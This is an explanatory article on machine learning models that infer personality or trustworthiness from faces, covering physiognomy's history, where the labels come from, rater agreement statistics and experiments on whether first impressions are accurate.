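# Machine learning trait inference from faces and the weaknesses of its labels

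## What is trait inference from faces, and what are the models taught?

Trait inference from faces is the use of machine learning to judge a person's character from a photograph of their face. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as honesty or extraversion, and the software returns it as a score or a category. Researchers have built models to infer trustworthiness, competence, personality and criminality. Companies also sell them. The Israeli startup Faception, for example, advertised that it could spot terrorists and paedophiles by their faces, according to Jesse Emspak's 2017 Undark article *Facing Facts*.

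*Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) describes one such model. A volunteer uploads a portrait. Software converts it to greyscale, crops it to a square 224 pixels wide and moves the pupils to a standard position. A neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, reduces the picture to 128 values. A second network turns those values into five scores, including one for conscientiousness, or how organised, productive and responsible the person is. The software computes these scores from the photograph alone, without any record of the person's work or reports from people who know them.

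The five scores follow the Big Five, the standard scheme in personality research. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) ran an updated version of the same model on photographs of about 96,000 business school graduates. In their definitions, openness covers curiosity and imagination; conscientiousness covers organisation and responsibility; extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy; agreeableness covers compassion, respectfulness and trust; and neuroticism covers anxiety, depression and emotional volatility. Each trait is a scale, and most people are near the middle.

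### Identity, mood and character

Face recognition, used at passport gates, checks whether two photographs show the same person. *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (Goldenfein, 2019) distinguishes identifying people from classifying them, which means using software to infer what type of person someone is or how they are likely to act. Anyone can check whether an identification is correct, but that is often not true of a classification of character.

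Recognizing faces and inferring traits from them are easy to confuse because both can use the same network. The network that produces the 128 values in the conscientiousness model was trained on about two million web photographs to tell faces apart, and Kachur and colleagues checked it on 40,000 images of 800 people. Nothing in that stage concerned personality, so its success at telling faces apart does not show that faces carry information about character.

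Trait inference also differs from reading expressions, which can change in seconds, whereas traits should be stable. The Boston firm Affectiva, for instance, offered software that read a person's momentary emotional state and made no claim about innate personality. A trait reading should not change when a person smiles, but Jonathan Jarry describes one that did in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*. A face-reading app told him that he was a "bear" with a choleric-melancholic temperament. When he retook the photograph with a smile and the same clothes, background and lighting, the app classified him as a sanguine-phlegmatic "horse". Kachur and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking volunteers for neutral expressions and discarding pictures that a commercial emotion detector scored as expressive, though they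 concede that slight expressions may have got through.

### Physiognomy, old and new

Physiognomy is the belief that lasting features of the face or body reveal character. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg's 1778 definition, which *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints, excludes "all temporary signs of emotions". The belief itself is much older. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) notes that Babylonians read omens in facial features some four thousand years ago, and that early accounts describe Aristotle and Pythagoras considering faces when they chose students.

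In the late 1700s the Swiss theologian Johann Lavater popularised physiognomy with books full of hand-drawn portraits. In the nineteenth century the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso made it seem scientific by arguing that criminals were throwbacks to an earlier stage of human evolution, recognisable by a sloping forehead or an asymmetrical face. A handbook from 1902 listed a drooping nose as evidence of deceit and a squared-off ear as a sign of honesty.

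In 1877 Francis Galton, the founder of British eugenics, laid photographs of criminals over one another, expecting the average to show a criminal type. Instead, the villainous look faded and left what Galton called the "common humanity" of the sitters. The Nazi state nevertheless later measured skulls and noses and recorded eye colour to sort people by race.

Accounts differ on when physiognomy lost its standing. Goldenfein holds that scientists had discredited it before Galton began, while Undark says Lombroso's ideas were abandoned in the years after the Second World War. Both may be right, since scientists can reject a practice decades before governments stop using it.

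Physiognomy returned in about 2016, when Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang posted a paper suggesting that software could pick out convicted criminals from photographs alone. A year later Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University released one on detecting sexual orientation. Supporters of this research, who do not usually defend Lavater, argue that the old physiognomists had crude instruments and that a neural network can find patterns too fine or too spread out to detect by eye or with calipers. Kachur and colleagues, for example, call the links between single features and personality "weak, contradictory or even non-existent", but expect more from the face as a whole. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) reply that machine learning is bringing junk science back into the literature by making it look legitimate.

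A machine learning model could in principle detect things in a face that cruder methods missed, but whether it has detected character depends on what its developers trained it to predict.

### Learning from labels

Nearly all of these models are trained by supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer, called a label. For example, a developer who wants software to price houses from photographs collects thousands of pictures and labels each with a price. The program starts with arbitrary settings, guesses a price, compares the guess with the label and adjusts its settings slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then tests it on houses that were not in the training set.

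If her labels are estate agents' guesses rather than sale prices, the program learns to predict the guesses, including the agents' shared mistakes. It may still score very well on the final test, because the test uses agents' guesses too. The same holds for faces. Kachur and colleagues trained their personality network on 28,230 photographs of 11,202 people and tested it on 1,245 others. The test measured how closely the output matched the labels, so it could not show whether the labels were right.

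Labels for faces come from four places.

For *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) collected more than a million judgements of faces from strangers. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least thirty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework, rated each of 1,004 faces on each of 34 attributes by moving a slider between poles such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". The average position of the slider is the rating label. It can only measure how a face strikes the average rater, because a computer generated all 1,004 faces and there is no real person whose trustworthiness could be measured.

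Other rating labels are harder to interpret. *Knowing You at First Glance* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that gives social robots a first impression of a new user by sorting faces into the sixteen Myers-Briggs types. Its labels are votes from a website, the Personality Database, matched to pictures from large face collections, one of them a set of celebrity photographs. The votes seem to be about known people rather than particular pictures. If so, voters may have had films and interviews in mind, and the labels reflect reputation more than first impressions.

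The conscientiousness model learned from self-report labels, which record how people describe themselves on a questionnaire. The researchers recruited volunteers through social network advertisements, and each volunteer answered 75 questions in Russian, fifteen for each trait, in return for a free personality report. The researchers discarded 1,416 sets of answers because the respondent had given the same reply more than ten times in a row, and another 1,618 because they looked like random clicking.

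**Records.** An outcome label comes from a record of something that happened to the person, such as a conviction, a salary or a loan default. Wu and Zhang's label was a conviction, which answers whether the police caught this person and a court found them guilty. That question overlaps with whether the person committed a crime, but plenty of offenders never see a courtroom. Pay records have their own complications. Guenzel and colleagues wanted to know whether face scores track earnings, and they had no payslips to compare them with. A data firm, Revelio Labs, had estimated each salary from such things as employer, position, location and seniority. (They used pay to check the scores; the model itself had learned only from questionnaires.)

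Vision-language models learn from images paired with text from the web. The captions or surrounding words serve as labels, so no one has to rate the faces for trustworthiness, and the labels roughly reflect which words people put near similar faces. Wolfe and colleagues studied 43 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. They measured how much closer each model placed a face to a phrase such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing" than to its opposite, then compared the results with human ratings of the same faces. The models had learned human-like impressions, but impressions of less visible traits, such as trustworthiness, emerged only in models trained on about 2.3 billion image-caption pairs.

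In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed pairs of artificial faces to the chatbots GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked which person was more competent. The models picked the face that people tend to rate higher in 89 to 96 per cent of trials.

### Correlation, reliability, validity and confounds

Researchers usually report a face model's performance as a correlation, r, which measures the strength of a linear relation between two quantities on a scale from −1 to 1. Height in inches and height in centimetres correlate at 1. Height and weight have a positive correlation below 1, because some short people are heavy. Height and the last digit of a phone number correlate at about 0. The correlation is negative when one quantity falls as the other rises, as with outdoor temperature and heating bills.

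For conscientiousness, Kachur and colleagues report correlations between predicted and questionnaire scores of 0.36 in men and 0.34 in women. The correlation was weakest for openness in women, at 0.14, and the average over all traits was 0.24. They calculate that, at this average, the model correctly picks which of two random people scored higher on a trait 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. By the same arithmetic, a correlation of 0.36 gives about 62 per cent. Even that correlation, the highest, accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores, so the statistical relation is real but the predictions are a poor guide to any one person.

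Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when someone steps off and on again. The conscientiousness model is fairly reliable. Depending on the trait, between 79 and 88 per cent of the variation in its scores came from differences between people rather than between photographs of the same person.

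Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A shoe-size gauge is reliable because it gives the same reading every time, but it would not be a valid test of honesty. Likewise, a hundred raters can agree that a man looks dishonest when he is not. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, consider most of the quick judgements people make from faces to be either invalid or of unknown validity.

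A confound is a third factor that makes two things appear directly related. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. In face data, age is an obvious candidate. Kachur and colleagues trained separate models for men and women, so sex cannot explain their correlations, but each model covered adults from 18 to 60. If older volunteers describe themselves as more conscientious, a network could predict conscientiousness partly from signs of age such as wrinkles. The photograph is another candidate, since people choose their own lighting, angle and camera, and those choices may reflect personality. The researchers say they cannot separate such effects from those of the face itself.

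### The impression and the person

A trait impression is a trait that an observer attributes to a stranger from the face, whether or not the stranger has it. A model can predict these impressions very well even if its predictions contain no information about the stranger's actual traits. Wolfe and colleagues, following Peterson and colleagues, similarly distinguish between estimating whether the average person would find a face trustworthy, which is a study of bias, and estimating from the face whether its owner is trustworthy, which would be physiognomy.

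The two tasks also need different tests. To test an impression model, it is enough to compare its predictions with new raters' judgments of the same faces. Testing a model of a person's actual traits requires independent evidence of how that person behaves, which is much harder to get.

Researchers sometimes blur the distinction between predicting how people perceive a face and predicting the person's actual traits. After the criminality paper, Wu trained a model on pictures of women that a group of young Chinese men had matched with words such as "coquettish" and "pompous". The abstract acknowledged that the algorithm only repeated human perceptions, but it also raised the possibility of predicting "personality traits and behavioral propensity" from faces. Wu told Undark that the study "concludes NOTHING about the validity of these perceptions".

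Models that predict only people's impressions of faces are also disputed. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* describes what people think, and Wolfe and colleagues see such models as useful for studying where human bias comes from. But *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022), a comment on an algorithm that scored portraits for trustworthiness, objects that software which captures only perceptions still turns a human prejudice into a system. This objection is strongest when somebody acts on the score.

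Lehr and colleagues cite research in which facial appearance influences votes, criminal sentences and careers. A salary or prison term may therefore partly reflect how an employer or judge reacted to the person's face, and a model that predicts either one from photographs may have learned that reaction rather than anything about the person.

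## Do people agree about what a face shows?

People form an impression of a stranger's character almost as soon as they see the face. Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, ran five experiments, one each for attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness, and varied how long volunteers saw each unfamiliar face. Judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated highly with those made without a time limit, and a longer look did not significantly raise the correlation. Todorov could not yet explain, for example, what makes a face look competent, which he called "the subject of another study, one that needs to be done" in Princeton University's *Snap judgments decide a face's character, psychologist finds* (2006).

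### Two dimensions or more

Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) partly answered this question in *The functional basis of face evaluation*. They asked 55 people to describe neutral faces in their own words, then picked fourteen traits that covered 68 per cent of the descriptions. Another 327 people scored the same faces on those traits and on dominance. The researchers dropped two traits because the raters agreed too little about them. Scores on the remaining traits were strongly correlated. For example, faces that scored high on responsibility usually scored high on attractiveness too. To deal with this overlap, the researchers used principal components analysis, a method that replaces many correlated scores with a few underlying scales.

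Two scales accounted for most of the variance, or spread, in the ratings. Valence, which runs from bad to good, accounted for 63.3 per cent and almost matched ratings of trustworthiness, with a correlation of 0.92. Dominance accounted for 18.3 per cent. Roughly, valence is about whether a person seems to mean harm, and dominance whether they seem able to do any. A threatening face combines low valence with high dominance. Among 300 computer-generated faces, ratings of threat correlated at −0.65 with trustworthiness and at 0.68 with dominance.

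Later researchers found more dimensions when they changed the photographs or the trait words. Photographs of people of more varied ages yielded a third dimension, which combines youth and attractiveness. Lin, Keles and Adolphs (2021), in *Four dimensions characterize attributions from faces*, suspected that earlier lists of a dozen or so traits were too short, and had 1,500 people rate 100 white faces using 100 English words. They found four dimensions: warmth, competence, femininity and youth. When they reduced their data to the thirteen words closest to Oosterhof and Todorov's, they recovered the older two-dimensional model. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on which words researchers give their raters.

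Whether people judge faces on the same dimensions also depends on the statistical method. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a collaboration of 117 laboratories, tested the two-dimensional model of valence and dominance on more than 11,000 people in eleven world regions. With the original method, which forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated, both appeared in every region except Eastern Europe, where dominance was too closely tied to valence to meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance. When the researchers used a method that lets the dimensions correlate, they found more than two in every region, and the patterns differed between regions. Valence seems fairly well supported across regions, but it is much less clear whether dominance is a separate, universal second dimension.

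### How a resting face comes to look friendly

To find the features behind each scale, Oosterhof and Todorov fitted a computer model of face shape to people's ratings of the 300 generated faces. They then used the model to greatly exaggerate the features that make new faces look trustworthy or untrustworthy, and nineteen volunteers sorted the faces by expression. The volunteers labelled the unexaggerated faces neutral, the very trustworthy ones happy and the most untrustworthy ones angry, even though the model was based on ratings of faces meant to have no expression. Exaggerating dominance mostly made faces look more masculine and mature.

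Oosterhof and Todorov explain this as overgeneralisation. Reading expressions is useful because a smile suggests that a person is safe to approach and an angry look suggests the opposite. People apply the same ability to faces that merely resemble an expression. If the corners of a woman's mouth turn up at rest, observers see something like a faint smile, take it as a sign of what she is generally like, and judge her warm. They may likewise judge a man with low, down-turned brows unfriendly. Adults with round faces and large eyes strike many people as naive, on this account because they look a little like babies. These judgements don't depend on what the people are really like.

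Over and Cook (2026), in *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions*, accept the effect but think its name obscures what happens. A viewer of a photograph cannot watch the face move, so the visual system has to guess whether the person is smiling or the mouth is just shaped that way. It guesses a smile because smiles are common and mouths with that shape are rare. On their view, the observer is reading emotion in the ordinary way but mistakenly, and the person is misjudged under either description.

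Psychologists also dispute whether people are born with links between faces and traits. According to some evolutionary accounts, natural selection favoured quick guesses about who is dangerous, even inaccurate ones, because missing a threat does more harm than a false alarm. Over and Cook argue that people learn most of the links, many of them from picture books, cartoons and films in which the villain is bald or disfigured. They point out that quick judgements need not be innate, because practised skills such as reading are fast too. In one experiment they describe, volunteers judged people in glasses more intelligent after a tenth of a second, even when told to ignore the glasses, and this link cannot be innate.

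### What a face looks like and what it is doing

Over and Cook's larger complaint is that a photograph records both lasting features, such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes, and behaviour, such as expression, tilt of the head and direction of gaze. If a rater calls a smiling man trustworthy, the judgement may rest on the smile, and a study that uses one picture per person cannot separate the effect of the smile from that of his lasting features. Over and Cook compare judging lasting features to judging a book by its cover, whereas an expression may give a little information about the person.

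Confusion between emotional expression and trustworthiness has affected evidence about infants. Seven-month-old German babies looked longer at computer-generated faces that adults found trustworthy, which seemed to show an inborn response to facial structure. Eggleston and colleagues later had adults rate the same faces for emotion, and the "trustworthy" faces looked happier than the others and the "untrustworthy" ones angrier. Babies can tell a smile from a scowl by about five months, so they may have preferred the happier-looking faces.

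People's judgements of a face depend partly on which photograph they see. In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins and colleagues (2011) collected images of people from the internet and found that ratings of attractiveness varied more between pictures of one person than between people. In *Misleading First Impressions*, Todorov and Porter (2014) found that a range of social judgements, including judgements of character, varied about as much between images of the same person as between people, or more. Volunteers also chose different pictures of the same person for a dating profile and for a political campaign. A rating therefore applies to a particular photograph, and another photograph of the same person taken that afternoon might be rated differently.

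Asking everyone to look neutral is of limited help, because a tiny change in expression can make a face look sad or angry to viewers. Over and Cook suggest photographing everyone smiling, since viewers rarely mistake happiness for anything else, or photographing each person with several expressions. Either change should make it easier to see how much lasting features contribute on their own.

### How much of a rating comes from the face

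People give different scores to the same photograph. In *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception* (2017), Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues analyzed nearly 700,000 ratings of some 3,350 faces by about 6,600 people and divided the variance among three sources. The first is the face, since some faces get higher scores from almost everybody. The second is the rater, since some people give high scores to everyone. The third is the pairing of rater and face, or personal taste, as when one rater warms to brown-eyed people and another to blue-eyed ones.

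Averaged over trustworthiness, dominance and youthful attractiveness, the face accounted for 17.7 per cent of the variance in ratings and the rater for 22.8 per cent. The face's share was 23.4 per cent for trustworthiness and 13.1 per cent for dominance. For single traits it ranged from 6.2 per cent for creativity to 70.6 per cent, and was highest for visible traits such as how typical a face is of its race or gender. These shares depend on the set of faces used. When the faces look alike on a trait, the face explains less of the variance, so the researchers used images from varied sources, ranging from mugshots to Facebook profiles.

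Most of those raters had seen each face only once, so their personal taste could not be told apart from carelessness. Hehman and colleagues therefore asked 211 new people to rate 50 faces twice. If a rater gives a face the same unusual score both times, the score probably reflects taste. In these repeated ratings, the pairing of rater and face accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variance in trustworthiness and 39.5 per cent in dominance. Hehman and colleagues suspect that people mean different things by dominance, since some may picture an intimidating build and others a confident smile. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* also found that personal taste outweighed shared taste in judgements of dominance from faces, while the two were about equal for trustworthiness, competence and friendliness.

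*Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* (Hester, Xie and Hehman, 2021) applies the same calculation to about 2.6 million ratings from the eleven-region project, in which everyone rated 120 faces twice. Averaged over thirteen traits, the face accounted for 10.0 per cent of the variance, the rater for 29.1 and the particular pairing of rater and face for 15.6. Most of the remainder, about 42 per cent of the total, was inconsistency, such as a rater scoring the same face differently the second time. The two studies' estimates of how much is taste differ by a factor of two. In both, the face accounts for less than a third of the variance in judgements of character.

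### What averaging hides

These figures look hard to square with the near-perfect agreement that papers on faces often report. Psychologists usually measure agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which is the correlation they would expect between their averaged ratings and the averages from a second group of raters of the same size. Alpha depends on the number of raters, k, as well as on r, the average correlation between any two of them:

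α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Hester and colleagues' variance shares imply a correlation (r) of about 0.15 between two raters' scores. The face accounts for 10 of the roughly 68 percentage points of variance left after removing country effects and differences in raters' general generosity. The generosity differences are removed because they do not affect a correlation. With an r this low, one rater's scores are a poor guide to another's. Yet the formula gives an alpha of 0.84 for thirty raters and 0.98 for 250. The project's alpha for trustworthiness, among its 263 raters in the United States and Canada, was also 0.98.

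Averaging has this effect because the disagreements cancel. A generous rater adds about the same amount to every face, which leaves their order unchanged. One person's liking for red hair offsets another's dislike of it, and slips of attention even out. The part that raters share remains, however small it was to begin with. Traditional analyses of how people judge one another look only at this shared part, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*. Likewise, the 63.3 per cent that Oosterhof and Todorov credited to valence is a share of the variance in averaged ratings, so it describes how the consensus is organised and does not measure how much any two people agree.

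A label based on ratings from thirty or more strangers can be very reliable and still poorly predict what any one of them thought of the face.

### Whose impressions?

In Hester and colleagues' data, country and region, alone or in combination with the face, accounted for only 3.2 per cent of the variance in ratings. The figure was also low when the researchers analysed Asian, Black, Latinx and White faces separately. But laboratories had recruited the raters, whose average age was under 23, and young people within reach of a psychology laboratory may have much in common wherever they live.

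Studies of more isolated groups found bigger differences. Over and Cook describe a comparison between American students and the Tsimane, an indigenous people in Bolivia. Both groups judged attractive faces more sociable and knowledgeable. However, the students agreed closely on which American faces looked sociable or deserving of respect, while agreement among the Tsimane was not statistically significant. A babyish face had no effect on any of the Tsimane's ratings. A study of twelve societies found that people in urbanised places linked masculine faces with aggression more strongly, and urbanisation accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences between societies. Over and Cook think films and picture books may explain this pattern, though city life differs from foraging in many other ways. They add that agreement between cultures may be inflated, because people everywhere respond to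 smiles and scowls in the photographs.

The race of the rater and of the face matters too. When Israeli and Japanese volunteers rated faces that ranged from typically Japanese to typically Israeli, each group found faces typical of its own more trustworthy. In a British study from 2023, White participants judged a set of Black faces less intelligent than Black participants did, and Black participants judged a set of White faces less likeable than White participants did. Because all of these raters lived in Britain, an analysis by country would attribute the disagreement to how individual raters respond to particular faces. If nearly all the raters were White, averaging their ratings would not remove the disagreement, and those Black faces would get lower intelligence scores than a panel of Black raters would have given them.

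## Are people's judgements of character from faces correct?

Strangers can agree about a person's character from their face and all be wrong. To test how accurate these judgements are, researchers photograph a group of people, known as targets, and measure their character with a questionnaire, a game or reports from people who know them. They then show the photographs to other volunteers and compare the volunteers' guesses with the measurements.

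Volunteers who judge character from faces usually score at chance or slightly above it. Psychologists who think the small advantage is real call it a "kernel of truth" in first impressions. Sceptics attribute it to the design of the experiments.

### Why a face might be linked to character

Genes and hormones might shape both faces and temperament. Boys' and girls' faces become more different at puberty, partly because boys' testosterone rises, and testosterone may affect the developing nervous system at the same time. A boy with more testosterone could develop a more masculine face and a shorter temper without either causing the other. *In your face* (Carré and McCormick, 2008) offers this as a possible explanation for a link between face shape and aggression in men.

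Habitual expressions might also leave marks on the face. Someone who has frowned for forty years may have creases from it, and strangers who take those creases as a sign of bad temper would then sometimes be right.

Other people's reactions could also create a link between faces and character. In four studies, Haselhuhn, Wong and Ormiston (*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2013) found that volunteers behaved more selfishly towards men with wide faces, which provoked selfish behaviour in return. A man treated this way for years might become as selfish as strangers assumed. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Broader Faces Signal Antisocial Traits?*, Michal Kosinski makes a similar point about attractive people. They receive better treatment and earn more, he notes, and research suggests that this makes them less alert to social injustice. He thinks it would be extraordinary if faces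 and psychological traits had no connection at all.

If people's faces shape their personalities by affecting how others treat them, unrelated people who look almost identical should develop similar personalities. Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) report in *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces* that studies of such look-alikes have found little sign of this.

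Supporters of the kernel of truth idea also argue that natural selection may have favoured people who could spot a cheat at a glance. But selection would also favour cheats who looked honest. If some facial feature reliably marked honest people, dishonest people who happened to have it would prosper by exploiting others' trust, and the feature would gradually stop indicating honesty. *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) cites this objection from earlier critics.

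Even if faces and character are linked, the link may not help people judge character. A hormone might affect both jaw shape and temper, but by amounts too small to notice. People might also look at the wrong feature, or draw the opposite conclusion from the right one.

### The evidence for a kernel of truth

Much of the evidence that these judgements are correct comes from trust games. One player, the trustor, decides whether to send money to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever she sends, and the trustee decides how much to give back. Both gain if she trusts him and he shares, but he can keep everything. In the version with faces, she sees only his photograph, and the researchers already know what he did with the money.

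*The modular nature of trustworthiness detection* (Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys, 2013) reports five such studies. Players were somewhat more likely to send money to trustees who did repay it. More intelligent players were no better at this, and the skill seemed to take no effort. Players did worse with pictures that included hair and clothing, apparently because they began to reason consciously about what they saw, yet most people preferred to decide from such pictures. The researchers concluded that people read trustworthiness with a "modular" process, meaning a specialised one that runs automatically, like recognising a voice.

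Bonnefon's group and others put accuracy at about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?* (2017), the same three researchers reviewed economic games ranging from those with long personal meetings to those with passport-style pictures, and again described the advantage over chance as small but statistically significant.

In *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) combined the research on trustworthiness in two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). One compared faces to test whether the people whom raters considered trustworthy actually were, and found a correlation of 0.14. By the arithmetic that turned Kachur and colleagues' 0.24 into 58 per cent, someone with this level of accuracy would pick the more trustworthy of two strangers about 54 times in a hundred,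 which is close to the figure from the trust games.

The other meta-analysis compared raters with chance and found an effect size of 0.27. This measures how consistently raters beat chance, so it can be fairly large even if they beat it by very little. It was higher for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for agreeableness, criminality, honesty and repaying money.

Foo and colleagues found that people's judgements of character from faces are slightly accurate, but they doubt that this has any practical use. They also note that most of the studies came from Western countries and that many reported their methods unclearly. If many of the experiments in a meta-analysis share a flaw that inflates accuracy, the average will be inflated too.

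In *Trustworthiness perception at zero acquaintance*, Bonnefon argues that there is little evidence either that first impressions are prejudiced or that they are accurate, and that researchers should hold both claims to the same standard. That is a fair request, and it makes the newer experiments important, because their designers tried to give any accuracy a good chance of showing up.

### Guessing for money

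Jaeger and colleagues ran their trust game with students at the University of Zurich. A trustor who held 12 Swiss francs could send 10 to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the money to 30 francs, and the trustee could return any amount. Trustees played five anonymous rounds and chose how much to return before knowing whether the trustor had sent any money. The researchers measured each trustee's trustworthiness by the average amount returned. They photographed 31 trustees with neutral expressions from a fixed distance, then cropped out their hair and earrings.

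Another 131 students went through the 31 faces as trustors. Among the 56 who saw the unaltered photographs, the odds of sending money were 2.4 times as high when a student rated a face one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more trustworthy. The other 75 saw photographs that software had altered to make each trustee look either more or less trustworthy than in life. Their odds of sending money were 2.7 times as high for the more trustworthy-looking versions as for the less trustworthy-looking ones, although the people were the same.

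The students' choices were almost unrelated to how the trustees had behaved. If a trustee had returned one standard deviation more money, the odds that a student trusted him were 1.05 times as high, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.23, where 1 means no relation. The students earned an average of 257 francs over the 31 rounds, compared with 260 for someone choosing at random. They would have made 310 by never sending anything, since trustees returned less than seven francs on average and nine of the 31 never returned any.

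Perhaps some students sent money out of politeness, because refusing to trust a stranger feels rude. The researchers therefore asked 266 new participants to look at the same trustees and estimate how much each had returned, with higher earnings for better guesses. Their estimates were unrelated to the real amounts, both for the cropped photographs and for versions that showed the hair. The trustors' ratings of the faces after the game did favour the kernel of truth, with a very small but statistically significant relation to what the trustees had done. The same test in the guessing task found no relation.

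These results are strong evidence against an ability large enough to be useful in a trust game, but weaker evidence against a tiny one. There were only 31 trustees, all from one university, and the margin of error leaves room for a slight advantage.

Jaeger and colleagues used more faces in their 2024 tests of personality judgements. The pictures showed 140 female students at a German university, who had posed with neutral expressions against a white background and filled in a Big Five questionnaire. In the Netherlands, 223 psychology students each rated twenty of the faces on all five traits, and the most accurate student would win a €50 voucher. A one-point difference in the women's own scores, on a five-point scale, went with a difference of 0.011 points in the students' ratings. When the researchers tested each trait separately, they found no significant relation for any of the five.

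About 32 students scored each face, but even their average scores correlated with the questionnaires at only −0.08 to 0.09, depending on the trait. With 140 faces, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.17, so for most traits the study cannot rule out a true correlation as small as Foo and colleagues' 0.14.

The researchers then made the task easier by showing 423 American online workers pairs of faces, drawn from 280 men and women, and asking which person was more extraverted. They chose extraversion because earlier studies had reported the highest accuracy for that trait. Each worker judged 90 pairs, and 51.1 per cent of the answers were correct.

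Is that better than chance? By the usual test of significance it is, barely, with a p-value of 0.049. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations account for the data. Here, one explanation fixed accuracy at exactly 50 per cent and the other let it differ. The Bayes factor favoured 50 per cent by 28 to 1. The two answers look contradictory, but the approximation the researchers used explains the difference. It works out roughly as

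Bayes factor ≈ √n × e^(−z²/2)

where n is the number of judgements and z is the distance of the result from chance, in standard errors. With 423 people and 90 pairs, n is 38,070 and its square root is about 195. The result was about 1.97 standard errors from chance, which makes the other part of the formula about 0.144, and multiplying the two gives 28. The factor is large mainly because the sample is large. In effect, the formula treats an advantage of one percentage point, in so much data, as too small to be worth explaining. That is not quite proof that the advantage is zero.

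The workers' accuracy did not rise with the size of the difference in extraversion between the two people they compared. This is stronger evidence against the idea that they were seeing something real. If faces showed extraversion even faintly, a very outgoing person and a very shy one should be easier to compare than two people in the middle.

On average the workers expected to get 63 per cent of their answers right, and 84 per cent of them overestimated their score. They could bet ten coins on each answer, but they were no more accurate when they bet than when they didn't. They ended up with 913 coins, slightly more than the 900 expected by chance, but a person who is right 51 per cent of the time would win about that much without knowing which answers were more likely to be right. Such overconfidence seems to be common. In a survey that Jaeger and colleagues cite, 69 per cent of American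 and 47 per cent of Japanese respondents said they could tell how kind a person is from their face.

### How weak designs can produce accuracy

Earlier experiments that reported accuracy often had too few targets. The only previous study to test both accuracy and people's awareness of it used 21 targets and 25 raters, and many others had fewer than fifty of one or the other. Adding raters does little to help, because different raters form partly similar impressions of the same face. If a group of twenty targets happens to include a cheat who looks dishonest and an honest person who looks trustworthy, almost every new panel will judge those two correctly. Researchers will then keep finding accuracy that is due to the chance selection of targets.

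If a set of photographs gives an accurate result by luck, studies that reuse it are likely to repeat that result. According to Jaeger and colleagues, several of the trust-game papers by De Neys, Bonnefon and Hopfensitz used the same set of faces, and in two of them the researchers deliberately picked the trustees whom earlier players had judged most accurately. Those papers may be useful for other questions, such as whether the skill takes effort, but they can't count as new evidence that people have it.

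Studies that use composite faces have a related weakness. Researchers might blend photographs of the ten most extraverted people in a sample into one image, do the same with the ten least extraverted, and ask volunteers which image looks more outgoing. Blending is meant to cancel individual quirks and leave what extraverts have in common, but ten faces are too few for that. If three of the extraverts have round cheeks, the composite will have roundish cheeks, and every volunteer will respond to them. Adding more volunteers doesn't solve this, because they all compare the same two images. Placing the images side by side also draws attention to differences that nobody would notice in ordinary life.

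Little, Jones and colleagues, in *Accuracy in discrimination of self-reported cooperators using static facial information*, used this method with 193 people. They asked each person how likely they were to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Volunteers saw the composite of the most cooperative people as more cooperative. Volunteers were also somewhat accurate when they rated the individual faces, and the objection to composites does not apply to that result. However, the study measured only how people said they would play.

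Agreeableness is the only trait that volunteers judged correctly in all the composite studies Jaeger and colleagues could find. Their own raters, who looked at single faces, showed no accuracy for it. None of the composite studies found any accuracy for openness.

The conditions under which people judge character accurately also differ between studies. In trust games, Tognetti and colleagues reported accuracy for male faces but not female ones, and only in pictures that included hair. Bonnefon and colleagues reported better accuracy for female faces, and only in pictures that excluded hair. For emotional stability, one group succeeded only on women's faces and another only on men's. A real ability might well depend on such conditions, but it should then reappear when they are repeated. When Jaeger's group varied the target's sex and the picture's cropping in their trust experiments, neither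 affected accuracy.

Some of the remaining accuracy may come from how people behave in front of a camera. Judgements of extraversion tend to be more accurate when the people photographed choose their own expression, perhaps because outgoing people smile more readily. Volunteers who notice the smile are learning from behaviour, as Over and Cook would point out, and their success is little evidence that the shape of a face reveals character.

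### The facial width-to-height ratio

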